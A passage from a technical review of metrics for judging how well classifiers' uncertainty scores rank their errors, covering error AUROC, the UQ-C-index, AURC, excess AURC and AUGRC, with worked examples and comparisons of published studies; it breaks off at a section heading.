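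Pignet and colleagues prove the "only if" half differently, but their argument has a gap. They compare the score with a ranking that depends on which of the two predictions turned out to be wrong. A score computed from the inputs alone can't depend on that, so there is no contradiction if such a ranking does better. The formula from Clémençon and colleagues gives the conclusion without this step.

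The paper develops its theory for two-class problems and says that it extends to more classes by the usual one-versus-rest method. This step seems unnecessary for error AUROC, because the argument above uses only whether a prediction is right or wrong, however many classes there are.

Even the best possible score usually has an error AUROC well below 1. If a classifier is wrong with probability 0.1 on half of all inputs and 0.3 on the other half, the best possible score separates the two halves perfectly. Its error AUROC is still only 0.656, because a quarter of the errors occur in the safer half and 70% of predictions in the riskier half are right. On another data set, 0.656 might be a poor result. Error AUROC can therefore be used to compare how well two scores rank the same predictions, but not to determine how close the better one is to the ideal.

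The theorem also does not determine how the metric ranks imperfect scores. The formula weights each misordered pair by the difference in error probability, so the penalty is far larger for misordering cases with 1% and 60% risks of error than for misordering cases with 1% and 2% risks. That weighting seems right for deciding which cases to reject, but a different measure of agreement with φ could rank the same scores differently.

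### The UQ-C-index

Pignet and colleagues also propose a second metric, the UQ-C-index. Instead of recording each prediction as right or wrong, it uses the gap

Δ = 1 − p_y(x)

where p_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gave to the true label y. The index is the share of pairs in which the prediction with the larger gap also has the higher uncertainty score. It covers all pairs, including those in which both predictions are right or both are wrong.

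For two-class problems, they prove that the index is highest for a score that ranks inputs by the probability the classifier withholds from the most probable label. This label is the one that a classifier with perfect knowledge of the probabilities (the "Bayes classifier") would choose. Three invented tumours show how this target differs from the chance of error:

| Tumour | True probability of malignancy | Classifier's output | Chance that the label is wrong | Probability withheld from the most probable label |
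|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | malignant, 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | malignant, 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.70 | benign, 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Tumour C comes last under both targets, but they order A and B differently. Error AUROC is highest for scores that rank B as the safest, since its label is wrong only 10% of the time. The UQ-C-index is highest for scores that rank A as the safest, because the classifier has chosen the best available label for A and given it nearly all the probability.

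Pignet and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a model does well on the index by choosing the most probable label and not through lucky outcomes. The index might suit a researcher who wants to know where a model has learned the right decision. It seems the wrong target for deciding which patients to refer, because the label for A is wrong almost half the time. When the input fully determines the true label, luck has no effect, and similar scores do well on both metrics.

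The index has another drawback when the uncertainty score comes from the same probabilities as the gap. Suppose the ten predictions are for a two-class problem and the score is one minus the largest probability. For a right prediction, the gap equals the score, so all 21 pairs of right predictions are automatically in the correct order. For a wrong prediction, the gap is one minus the score, so all 3 pairs of wrong predictions are in the wrong order. Only the 21 mixed pairs test whether the score separates right predictions from wrong ones. On these pairs the index agrees with error AUROC, and 16 are in the correct order. The UQ-C-index is (21 + 0 + 16) / 45 = 0.822.

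Higher accuracy can therefore raise the UQ-C-index even if the ranking of errors does not improve. For the 73 predictions with three errors, the index is 0.98, although the error AUROC is still 0.762.

### Comparing the metrics with known and estimated probabilities

To see how the metrics treat imperfect scores, Pignet and colleagues needed data with a known or estimable φ. For each model and score, they computed the error AUROC from ordinary labels. They also computed the Kendall correlation between the score and φ. This correlation is the share of pairs that the two put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If error AUROC is a good substitute for knowing φ, scores with a high error AUROC should also have a high Kendall correlation.

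The synthetic data consisted of 1,000 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, so a formula gave the probability of each label at every point. The researchers trained small neural networks on 600 points and tested them on the other 400. They varied the network, the training settings and the method of computing uncertainty. The methods included ensembles of 5 or 10 networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction while switching off random parts of the network.

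For real data they estimated φ from human annotations. If 80% of annotators chose the same label as the classifier, the estimated chance of error was 20%. They did this with three collections:

- CIFAR10-H, which adds more than 500,000 human judgments to the CIFAR-10 test images. They took 116 networks trained on ImageNet and retrained the last layer of each.
- R-ImageNet, a relabelled version of the ImageNet validation images, with the same 116 networks unchanged.
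- OASST2, from which they used about 6,600 texts in various languages. Seventy language models classified each text into 15 categories without further training, and the researchers merged the categories into "positive" and "negative".

The uncertainty score for all the real data was the entropy of the class probabilities. The table gives the correlation, across models and scores, between each metric and the Kendall correlation with a target ranking:

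| Data | Error AUROC and chance of error (95% interval) | UQ-C-index and chance of error | UQ-C-index and its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 94.6% (93.4 to 95.6) | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR10-H | 65.2% (54.0 to 74.8) | about 0% | 95.6% |
| R-ImageNet | 99.6% (99.4 to 99.7) | 40.2% | 88.1% |
| OASST2 | 82.5% (73.1 to 88.8) | 74.0% | 98.9% |

The 99.6% for R-ImageNet, for example, means that networks with a higher error AUROC also ranked the images more like the human annotations did. The figure could be this high even if none of the networks matched the human ranking very well, so it does not show that they were uncertain about the same images as people.

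On all three real data sets, error AUROC followed the chance of error more closely than the UQ-C-index did, as the theory suggests. On the synthetic data, the UQ-C-index followed it slightly more closely, possibly because it uses the classifier's probabilities as well as the labels and so varies less by chance when the test set has only 400 points. The UQ-C-index's high correlations with its own target are weaker evidence than they look, because that target also contains the classifier's probabilities.

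Some of the synthetic runs had negative Kendall correlations, and their error AUROC was mostly below 0.5, as it should be. But a high correlation is easier to get when terrible scores are mixed with good ones. The synthetic result is therefore weaker evidence of whether the metric can pick the best of several good scores, which is the choice researchers usually face.

The difference between CIFAR10-H and R-ImageNet probably has to do with the annotations. For R-ImageNet, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected five human assessments of every proposed label and kept 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, so at least 77% of those images have a single label. Although Pignet and colleagues used the underlying scores rather than the final yes-or-no decisions, the estimated chance of error must often have been close to 0 or 1. In that case, comparing with the human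 annotations is nearly the same as comparing with right-or-wrong labels, and the 99.6% agreement is partly a consequence of that similarity.

On CIFAR10-H, many pairs of images differ only slightly in how many annotators dissented. The Kendall correlation penalizes misordering such a pair as much as any other, while error AUROC hardly penalizes it. A correlation of 65.2% is therefore consistent with error AUROC working as intended, but it does mean that error AUROC is a poor guide to how well a score ranks images that differ slightly in human agreement.

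The intervals in the table are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if the 116 networks were independent. Many of the networks are closely related, including eight versions of VGG and five of ResNet, and all were trained on ImageNet.

### Wrong labels and partly wrong predictions

Error AUROC depends on the test labels being right, but they are often wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the ImageNet validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. They also found that 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

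A wrong label can greatly increase the area over the curve when the classifier was right and confident, because the test then records a confident error. Suppose the prediction at position 4 was correct but its label was wrong. Correcting the label leaves two errors and eight correct predictions, which make 16 pairs. Only one pair is misordered, so the area over the curve falls from 0.238 to 0.063. With a test set this small, chance could produce a change of the same size. Pignet and colleagues warn against ignoring random variation in the metric and note that the usual significance tests for ROC areas apply to it.

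When several people have labelled each case, the metric can take their disagreement into account. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) gives formulas for a ROC curve in which a case can be partly positive, and shows that using them on medical images can substantially change which method ranks best. The same formulas work for errors. If half the annotators agreed with the prediction at position 4, that prediction counts as half wrong and half right, and the area over the curve is 0.167.

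### Disagreement is not the same as error

Human annotations estimate the chance of error only if annotators disagree in proportion to the true uncertainty, and this is doubtful for a photograph of an animal. If 30 people see a cat in a blurred picture and 20 see a dog, the animal is still one or the other, and a classifier may recognise it better than they do.

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared the uncertainty of eight image classifiers with the amount of disagreement among annotators, regardless of which label each classifier chose. On CIFAR-10H, the rank correlations for individual models had absolute values between 0.24 and 0.35. For 5,044 of the 10,000 images, all eight classifiers gave the same label while at least one annotator dissented. They call such cases a critical failure because no rule based on agreement between models would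 send them to an expert.

This is too harsh as a judgement on error detection. Most of the classifiers mislabelled only 8 of the 5,044 images, so sending all 5,044 to an expert would have corrected about one label in 630. Many of the disagreements were also slight, since one dissenting vote among about 50 was enough to count. The result is more worrying for FER+, a collection of faces labelled by emotion. The classifiers agreed on 1,195 FER+ images that divided the annotators, and most of the classifiers were wrong on 103 of these. Singh and Pakrashi reply to this kind of objection that the truth is unknown when a system is in use, and that a contested case may deserve review even if the classifiers' label turns out to match the majority's.

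In content moderation, finding comments that people disagree about and finding harmful mistakes can require different uncertainty scores. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments, using data on the share of human raters who found each comment toxic. Yadav computed a ROC area using the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most as the positive class, instead of the model's errors. The model's uncertainty about its own yes-or-no answer had an area of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Yet the same score was the best signal for choosing which decisions to pass to a person when the aim was to reduce the harm from wrong removals and missed abuse.

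To find the contested comments, Yadav asked the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and averaged the entropies of the answers. This raised the area to 0.75. The size of the gain depends on the sample, which deliberately included many contested comments. On a set of 435 comments that several models had scored, the area rose from 0.56 to 0.61, and the extra questions made the result slightly worse for specialist toxicity classifiers.

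## Averaging misclassification over rejection rates on 523 ImageNet classifiers

A researcher who publishes an uncertainty score rarely knows what rejection rate its users will choose. One hospital might refer 20% of its scans to a specialist and another only 5%. Reporting accuracy at a single rejection rate also lets the researcher pick one that makes the method look good. Error AUROC doesn't require choosing a rejection rate, but it doesn't measure how many predictions are wrong. Averaging the error rate over all rejection rates gives one number that depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones.

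### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed this average because researchers had no agreed measure for ranking by confidence. One sorts the n test predictions from most to least certain and computes the selective error of the first k, for every k from 1 to n. The mean of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC:

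AURC = (1/n) × Σ (E_k / k)

where E_k is the number of errors among the k most certain predictions and the sum runs from k = 1 to n. "Risk" here means selective error, and "coverage" means the acceptance rate. Lower values are better. For the ten predictions, with errors at positions 4, 8 and 10, the terms are:

| Predictions accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
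| Selective error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.153 |
| Oracle ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.065 |
| Random ranking, on average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 |

Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, 0.847 here, is one minus AURC, apart from numerical details.

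AURC is the error rate a user would expect after picking a rejection rate uniformly at random. Real users don't choose that way, and seven of the ten terms above come from rejection rates of 30% or more, although Fumera and colleagues thought rates above 20% seldom practical. Galil and colleagues suggest averaging over only the plausible range when it is known. Between 0% and 20%, the score looks less impressive than it does over the full range, with a mean selective error for the ten predictions of 0.257, against 0.216 for the oracle and 0.300 for a random ranking.

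### Subtracting the oracle

Even an oracle ranking has to accept the errors eventually, so its AURC is above zero unless the classifier makes no errors at all. Geifman and colleagues subtract this unavoidable part and call the remainder excess AURC. For the ten predictions it is 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088. With a large test set, the oracle's AURC is approximately

e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

where e is the error rate. For a network that mislabelled about 29% of 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, the approximation gave 0.04800 and the exact sum 0.04802. For the ten predictions it gives 0.050 instead of 0.065, so small test sets need the exact sum.

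Geifman and colleagues used excess AURC to track how well a network's confidence scores ranked images during training. For the images the network was most confident about, the ranking improved until about epoch 130 and then deteriorated, and the final network was one of the worst at ranking them. For the least confident images, the ranking kept improving. They therefore took the confidence scores for easy images from earlier versions of the network, which improved on every method they had started from.

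The subtraction was also meant to make results comparable between problems with different error rates, but it only partly succeeds. The 73 predictions from the previous section, which include the same three errors as the original ten, show why:

| | 10 predictions | 73 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 4% |
| Error AUROC | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.015 |
| Excess AURC | 0.088 | 0.014 |

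The two sets have the same share of misordered pairs, but their excess AURC differs by a factor of more than six. A classifier with few errors has a low AURC even when it ranks them badly, so a bad ranking can add only a little to the oracle's AURC.

Galil and colleagues make the same point with two classifiers that give every prediction the same confidence, so neither ranks its errors. The one that is wrong 80% of the time has an excess AURC of 0.318, and the one that is wrong 20% of the time has 0.178. They conclude that the metric favours accurate models. This holds for most classifiers in use, but not for all. For an uninformative score, the excess is −(1 − e) ln(1 − e), where e is the error rate. It peaks at an error rate of 63% and then falls, so a classifier that is wrong 95% of the time would get 0.150, better than the one that is wrong 20% of the time.

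A further correction divides excess AURC by the difference in AURC between the random and oracle rankings. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, credit this rescaled version to Cattelan and Silva. An oracle gets 0 and an uninformative score gets 1, whatever the accuracy. Between those extremes, accuracy still has a small effect. The rescaled values are 0.38 for the ten predictions and 0.34 for the 73.

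### When the classifier itself changes

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that a metric that removes the effect of accuracy can give a worse system a better score. They trained a 100-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 images. They then counted the m correct predictions with the lowest confidence as wrong, leaving all confidence scores unchanged. The altered classifier makes at least as many errors as the original at every threshold, so the original is clearly better.

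| Correct predictions turned into errors (m) | 0 | 20 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| Error AUROC | 93.7% | 94.2% | 95.8% | 98.1% |
| AURC | 0.438% | 0.439% | 0.456% | 0.605% |

Error AUROC rises as the classifier deteriorates, while AURC correctly gets worse. This also happens if the prediction at position 9 of the ten becomes wrong. Accuracy falls to 60%, but error AUROC rises from 0.762 to 0.875 because the new error is near the uncertain end, where errors belong, and replaces a misplaced correct prediction. AURC worsens from 0.153 to 0.174. Excess AURC appears to improve, falling from 0.088 to 0.062, which confirms Ding and colleagues' claim that it has the same flaw as error AUROC.

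Galil and colleagues reply that no real network would change its labels and keep its confidence scores. That is fair, since the example is artificial. They also argue that the altered classifier is better in one respect, because with enough changes all its errors have lower confidence than its correct predictions, so a user can avoid them all. This argument fails because the alterations affect only the least certain of the correct predictions. A user who sets the threshold high enough to avoid all the errors would get the same labels from the original classifier.

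Their strongest reply is that, across 523 real networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and error AUROC was only 0.03, and the network with the highest error AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. But the correlation was −0.96 among seven ResNeXt networks and +0.84 among 31 vision transformers, so the near-zero overall correlation doesn't show that accuracy doesn't distort a particular comparison.

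The problem arises in practice because many methods for estimating uncertainty also change the classifier. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that each such method creates its own set of errors to detect, and so its own test set. In their CIFAR-100 results, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true label, had an error AUROC of 88.9%, against 87.4% for the largest softmax probability. But the classifier used with ConfidNet was right for 73.3% of the images, while the one used with the softmax score was right for 75.1%. These figures alone don't show which system would let fewer errors through.

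Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main metric because it settles such cases with a single number. That suits choosing between complete systems. Galil and colleagues object that, for work on the uncertainty score itself, a lower AURC may come only from more accurate predicted labels. Reporting accuracy alongside AURC helps separate gains in accuracy from gains in the uncertainty score.

### When accuracy is equal

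Ding and colleagues prove that, when two systems have equal accuracy, one system's ROC curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their risk-coverage curves.

To see why, suppose systems A and B each make 30 errors in 100 predictions and each accepts its 80 most certain. If A accepts 15 errors and B accepts 20, then A has rejected 15 wrong and 5 right predictions, and B has rejected 10 of each. A therefore has a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate, so its point on the ROC plot lies above and to the left of B's. Since ROC curves never fall, B's curve must pass below A's point. The argument works at any acceptance rate and also in reverse. It requires the two systems to be equally accurate because otherwise the same number of accepted errors would correspond to different true positive rates.

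The theorem does not apply to the areas when the curves cross. If the errors among the ten predictions were at positions 6, 7 and 8, error AUROC would be worse (0.714 instead of 0.762) but AURC would be better (0.146 instead of 0.153), because AURC gives extra weight to confident errors. So the claim by Ding and colleagues that AURC identifies the better model "just like" error AUROC is true only if one curve dominates the other.

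The two areas do often agree when all the scores come from one classifier. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a single network on CIFAR-10 and compared several uncertainty scores on 10,000 test images, of which the network mislabelled 708. One score was the distance between an image's internal features and the average features of its predicted class. Another combined this distance with entropy and the largest probability.

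| Uncertainty score | Error AUROC | AURC | Errors among the 5,000 most certain | Errors among the 9,000 most certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 | 281 |
| One minus largest probability | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 | 283 |
| All three signals combined | 0.881 | 0.0136 | 34 | 286 |
| Distance alone | 0.822 | 0.0185 | 48 | 461 |

Both metrics rank the scores in the same order, but the size of the difference in AURC can mislead a user who plans to reject only a few predictions. The combined score's AURC is almost 60% higher than entropy's, yet at a rejection rate of 10% it leaves only five more errors among the 9,000 accepted predictions. It does much worse at higher rejection rates, leaving four times as many errors as entropy among the 5,000 most certain predictions. These results come from one training run, so the tiny difference between entropy and the largest probability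 is not meaningful.

### 523 ImageNet classifiers

In the largest of these comparisons, Galil and colleagues tested 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, Torchvision and timm. They used the largest softmax probability as the confidence score in nearly all tests. The networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the study's findings about metrics and training methods matter more now than its ranking of the networks.

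Besides error AUROC, AURC and calibration error, the study measured the largest acceptance rate at which accuracy among the accepted predictions still meets a target. This metric suits someone who must meet a fixed accuracy standard, such as a company labelling a huge collection of photographs that can leave some unlabelled but needs the rest labelled accurately.

One vision transformer could accept 47% of the images at 99% accuracy and 80% at 95% accuracy. (A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with the kind of network originally designed for language.) Only vision transformers could accept more than 30% of the images at 99% accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large network of a different design, could not reach 95% accuracy at any acceptance rate, because too many of its most confident labels were wrong.

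ImageNet's labelling errors complicate the 99% target. If about 12% of the original labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues found, a network can match the labels on 99% of the images it accepts only if most of those images are labelled correctly. Its acceptance rate therefore depends partly on how well it rejects mislabelled images.

The metrics ranked the networks differently. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a small vision transformer, but its error AUROC was the lowest of all 523. ViT-B/32-SAM was more than 95% accurate at every acceptance rate below 50%. Galil and colleagues conclude that AURC is a bad choice as a single metric, since it could lead someone to deploy a network with a higher error rate at most acceptance rates because it is more accurate overall.

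The example shows that AURC is the wrong metric for a user who needs 95% accuracy, but not that it is wrong for everyone. A user who wants a label for nearly every image would still prefer the EfficientNet. Because the two networks' curves cross, no single number can rank them correctly for both users.

The acceptance rate at a fixed accuracy has weaknesses too. A classifier that already exceeds the target can accept every prediction, however badly it ranks them, although Galil and colleagues say that the metric effectively corrects for differences in accuracy. Their imaginary Model A, which is right 95% of the time and always equally confident, can accept 100% of its predictions at a target of 95% and none at a target of 96%. Researchers who can choose the target can make a method look good just as easily as those who can choose the rejection rate.

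#### Distillation and vision transformers

Among the training methods in the study, knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to imitate the outputs of a teacher network, improved error AUROC and calibration the most. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that had the same design and training except for the distillation. Distillation nearly always raised error AUROC, even when the teacher's uncertainty scores were much worse than the student's. In one set of pairs, the student was a slimmed-down copy of its teacher and still ranked its errors better than the teacher did, which Galil and colleagues could not explain.

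Error AUROC across the 523 networks ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. A large vision transformer had the highest value, 0.885. Plex L, a bigger transformer that other researchers had trained on four billion images partly to make its uncertainty estimates reliable, reached 0.877.

Only some ways of training vision transformers gave these results, so the transformer design alone does not explain them. Vision transformers from other training recipes were no better than many older networks. Galil and colleagues looked for what the successful recipes had in common. One used no pretraining on more images and two did without elaborate distortions of the training images, so neither technique could be the whole explanation. Only batch size, the number of images processed at each training step, separated the two groups. It was 4,096 in the successful recipes and at most 2,048 in the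 others. Galil and colleagues doubted that a twofold difference could matter so much. With only seven recipes to compare, some setting was likely to separate the groups by chance.

#### Results since and alongside

Other studies support using the largest softmax probability as a baseline. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with methods from several research fields, on images similar to the training data and on images that differed in various ways, and found it the best overall. In Gogulapati's experiment, the more elaborate scores also brought no useful gain.

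The evidence on Monte Carlo dropout is less consistent. Galil and colleagues found that it lowered error AUROC in all 11 networks they tried, in one case from 0.863 to 0.843. Jaeger and colleagues tested it with two types of network on six data sets. On test images from the same source as the training data, it raised error AUROC in 11 of the 12 cases, mostly by about one percentage point or less. The choice of confidence score could explain the disagreement. Galil and colleagues switched from the largest probability to entropy when they added dropout, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. Jaeger and colleagues used the largest probability both with and without dropout, but they sometimes trained the two sets of networks differently.

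Averaging separately trained networks may help more. Zhou and colleagues cite work suggesting that such ensembles mainly improve the labels, not the uncertainty scores. In Albzour and Lam's cervical-cell study, by contrast, an ensemble reduced mean AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0022 without a significant gain in accuracy. But the data set was small, and the usual significance test (p = 0.028) treats five overlapping training sets as independent.

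Later work has also added guarantees to the acceptance rate at a fixed accuracy. Gogulapati set thresholds on separate labelled images, using a statistical bound that held for all 315 rules at once with 95% confidence. With 1,000 labelled images and a maximum error rate of 5%, a threshold on entropy could accept 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. With 250 labelled images, it could accept 70.8%. Without the guarantee, the same score could have accepted at least 94% of the test images with an error rate below 5%. The guarantee lowers the acceptance rate this much partly because it covers so many rules.

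AURC is now also used as a training objective. Zhou and colleagues rewrote it as an average loss in which each prediction's weight depends on its confidence rank, then fine-tuned networks to minimise it. For one network, this lowered AURC on CIFAR-10 to 0.0447, 10% below the 0.0497 reached with ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 the reduction was only 2%. We can't tell from AURC alone whether these gains came from more accurate predictions or better confidence ranking.

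### Computing conventions

Published AURC values are not always comparable, because researchers compute the area in different ways. Even for the ten predictions, which have no ties, four versions give three clearly different results:

| Convention | AURC |
|---|---|
| Mean of the selective errors for k = 1 to 10 (Gogulapati) | 0.153 |
| Strict threshold, counting the error rate as zero when nothing is accepted | 0.123 |
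| Trapezoids from an acceptance rate of 0 to 1 (Jaeger and colleagues) | 0.138 |
| Trapezoids from 1/n to 1, divided by the width of that range (Albzour and Lam) | 0.154 |

The second version follows from a literal reading of the formula in Geifman and colleagues' paper. It uses the predictions' own confidence values as thresholds and accepts only predictions whose confidence exceeds the threshold, so it never accepts the least certain one. At the highest threshold it accepts nothing, and the error rate becomes zero divided by zero. Their formula for the oracle includes the full set, so using the two formulas together would give an excess AURC of 0.058 instead of 0.088. These discrepancies shrink as the test set grows and are negligible with 10,000 predictions.

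#### Ties

Ties can cause much larger errors, even in big test sets. Jaeger and colleagues found that the program published by Geifman and colleagues treated predictions with equal confidence as if they had a definite order, which could only be the arbitrary order produced by sorting. Model A gives every prediction the same confidence, so the order in the file could determine its AURC, which would be 0.001 if all the errors came last and 0.20 if they all came first. Averaging over random orders within each group of ties, as Gogulapati does, gives 0.05, the model's error rate.

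Jaeger and colleagues avoid the arbitrary order by drawing one point for each distinct confidence value and joining the points with straight lines. This can give a different result from averaging over random orders. Model B, the other stock-market model, has one confidence value for the 40% of its predictions that are right and a lower one for the rest. As the acceptance rate rises from 40% to 100%, its selective error rises from 0 to 0.6 along a curve that lies above the straight line. Averaging the selective error over all predictions gives 0.23, while the straight line gives 0.18. Galil and colleagues report 0.12, which matches neither method. Model A's 0.05 is lower than all three, so their conclusion that Model A has the better AURC still holds.

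#### The end point

When many predictions share the highest confidence, the curve has no measured point at low acceptance rates. Suppose a network gives 60% of its predictions a confidence of exactly 1, and 2% of those are wrong. Any threshold must then accept at least 60% of the predictions or none. Jaeger and colleagues found that one published program let the error rate drop to zero in this region. In this example, that would omit 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 from the area, more than the whole AURC of the best scores in Gogulapati's experiment. The omission favours networks that give many predictions the maximum confidence. Jaeger and colleagues instead carry the last measured error rate, here 2%, down to an acceptance rate of zero.

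#### Units, pooling and sample size

Some papers report AURC as a fraction and others as a percentage. Ding and colleagues' 0.438 is a percentage, equal to 0.0044 as a fraction. This is about half of Gogulapati's 0.0086, although the unconverted figure is about fifty times larger.

Studies that use cross-validation must also choose between averaging the AURC of each test part and pooling all the predictions before sorting them. In Albzour and Lam's results, the single network's AURC is 0.0045 by the first method and 0.0072 by the second, while the ensemble's is 0.0022 and 0.0020. The ensemble therefore looks about twice as good by the first method and nearly four times as good by the second. Pooling compares confidence scores from networks with different temperature settings, so a 0.95 from one may not mean the same as a 0.95 from another. Albzour and Lam rightly base their statistical tests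 on the separate parts.

Small samples add another source of error. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the AURC of a test set from the value that unlimited similar data would give. They prove that the usual estimate approaches this value as the test set size n grows, with an error that shrinks roughly as √(ln n / n). The estimate is generally biased in small samples, because a prediction's rank among a few dozen others only approximates its rank in the whole population.

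### Which errors the average counts

AURC normally uses a 0/1 loss, which counts a wrong prediction as one and a right prediction as zero, but it can also be defined with other losses. Ding and colleagues suggest one for medical images in which the classifier outlines an organ, where the overlap between the predicted and true outlines matters more than the share of correct pixels.

Zhou and colleagues also compute AURC with the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the classifier gave to the true label. This version responds to some calibration failures that the 0/1 version can't detect. If two classifiers predict the same labels and rank the inputs in the same order, they have the same AURC under the 0/1 loss, even if one is far more overconfident. The cross-entropy version would give them different values because it penalizes confident errors more heavily. In a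 two-class problem, a wrong label given with probability 0.60 adds 0.92 to the loss, and one given with probability 0.99 adds 4.6. However, the cross-entropy version no longer measures how often accepted predictions are wrong.

An average over all predictions can also hide a failure that affects only one class. In *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) trained networks on aerial photographs of two American cities to label each pixel as shadow or background. They tested these networks on a third city and compared them with networks trained on that city. For one network tested on Phoenix, AURC computed only on true shadow pixels was 0.26 higher than for the same kind of network trained on Phoenix. In an unfamiliar city, the networks still located shadows but gave them much lower probabilities.

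Background pixels showed almost no such effect. Across 63 combinations of network, training method and city, the average increase in AURC was 24 times smaller for background than for shadow. The more background a photograph contained, the less the failure on shadows would affect an AURC computed on all pixels together.

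## How a few confident errors change the ranking of methods

AURC depends heavily on where a classifier's most confident errors fall in its confidence ranking. It averages the selective error over every possible number of accepted predictions, so a confident error counts in almost every term of the average, including those with few other predictions to dilute it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this makes AURC unsuitable for comparing methods and propose a replacement. Two of them, Jaeger and Lüth, had recommended AURC as the main metric in 2022.

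### The weight of one error

An error at position j, counting from the most certain prediction, is among the k most certain predictions whenever k is at least j. Each time, it adds 1/k to the selective error. Averaged over all n values of k, its contribution to AURC is

w_j = (1/n) × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n)

With ten predictions, the weights are:

| Position of the error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
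|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to AURC | 0.293 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

An error at position 1 adds 29 times as much to the AURC as one at position 10. In the running example, the errors at positions 4, 8 and 10 add up to the AURC of 0.153 found earlier.

Swapping an error at position j with a correct prediction at position j + 1 lowers AURC by 1/(n × j). With n = 10, the reduction is 0.1 at the top of the list (from position 1 to 2) and 0.011 at the bottom (from 9 to 10). Error AUROC changes by the same amount for either swap, because each puts exactly one more pair in the right order.

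As a result, the two metrics can disagree about three rankings of the same ten predictions:

| Positions of the errors | Accuracy | Error AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 10 | 70% | 16/21 = 0.762 | 0.153 |
| 3, 9, 10 | 70% | 16/21 = 0.762 | 0.174 |
| 5, 7, 9 | 70% | 15/21 = 0.714 | 0.154 |

The first two rankings have equal accuracy and put equally many pairs in the wrong order, but their AURC differs by 0.021. Moving the second ranking's error at position 3 to position 4 lowers its AURC by 0.033, while moving the error at position 9 to position 8 raises it by only 0.013. The third ranking puts six pairs in the wrong order instead of five, yet it has a better AURC than the second because it has no error among the first four predictions.

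The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. Zhou and colleagues derive the weights for unlimited data. If q is the share of predictions at least as certain as a given one, an error on that prediction has weight −ln q, while the ordinary error rate gives every error a weight of 1. The −ln q weights average 1 over all predictions, so AURC is the error rate with some errors counted more heavily than others.

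In a test set of 10,000, the most certain prediction has a weight of 9.8 and the median one 0.69. Predictions in the least certain tenth have an average weight of 0.05, so an error on the most certain prediction counts as much as about 190 errors in that tenth.

### Counting undetected errors

Traub and colleagues replace the selective error with what they call generalized risk, which is the undetected-error rate: accepted wrong predictions divided by all predictions, rejected ones included. When a classifier accepts the k most certain of n predictions, with E_k errors among them, the two quantities are

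selective error = E_k / k

undetected-error rate = E_k / n

In the running example, accepting four predictions gives a selective error of 1/4 but an undetected-error rate of 1/10. Accepting more predictions can lower the selective error if enough of them are correct, but it can never lower the undetected-error rate, because errors already accepted remain accepted.

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC, is the undetected-error rate averaged over all acceptance rates. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives 0.095 for the ten predictions. (The plain mean for k = 1 to 10 is 0.11, and the difference disappears in large test sets.)

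Each error now contributes (n − j + ½) / n², which falls in equal steps from 0.095 at position 1 to 0.005 at position 10. Moving an error down one place anywhere in the list therefore lowers its contribution by 0.01. For the plain mean, the contribution is (n − j + 1) / n². The appendix by Traub and colleagues has −1 in place of +1. This is evidently a slip, because an error in last place would then reduce the total.

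### From AUGRC to AUROC

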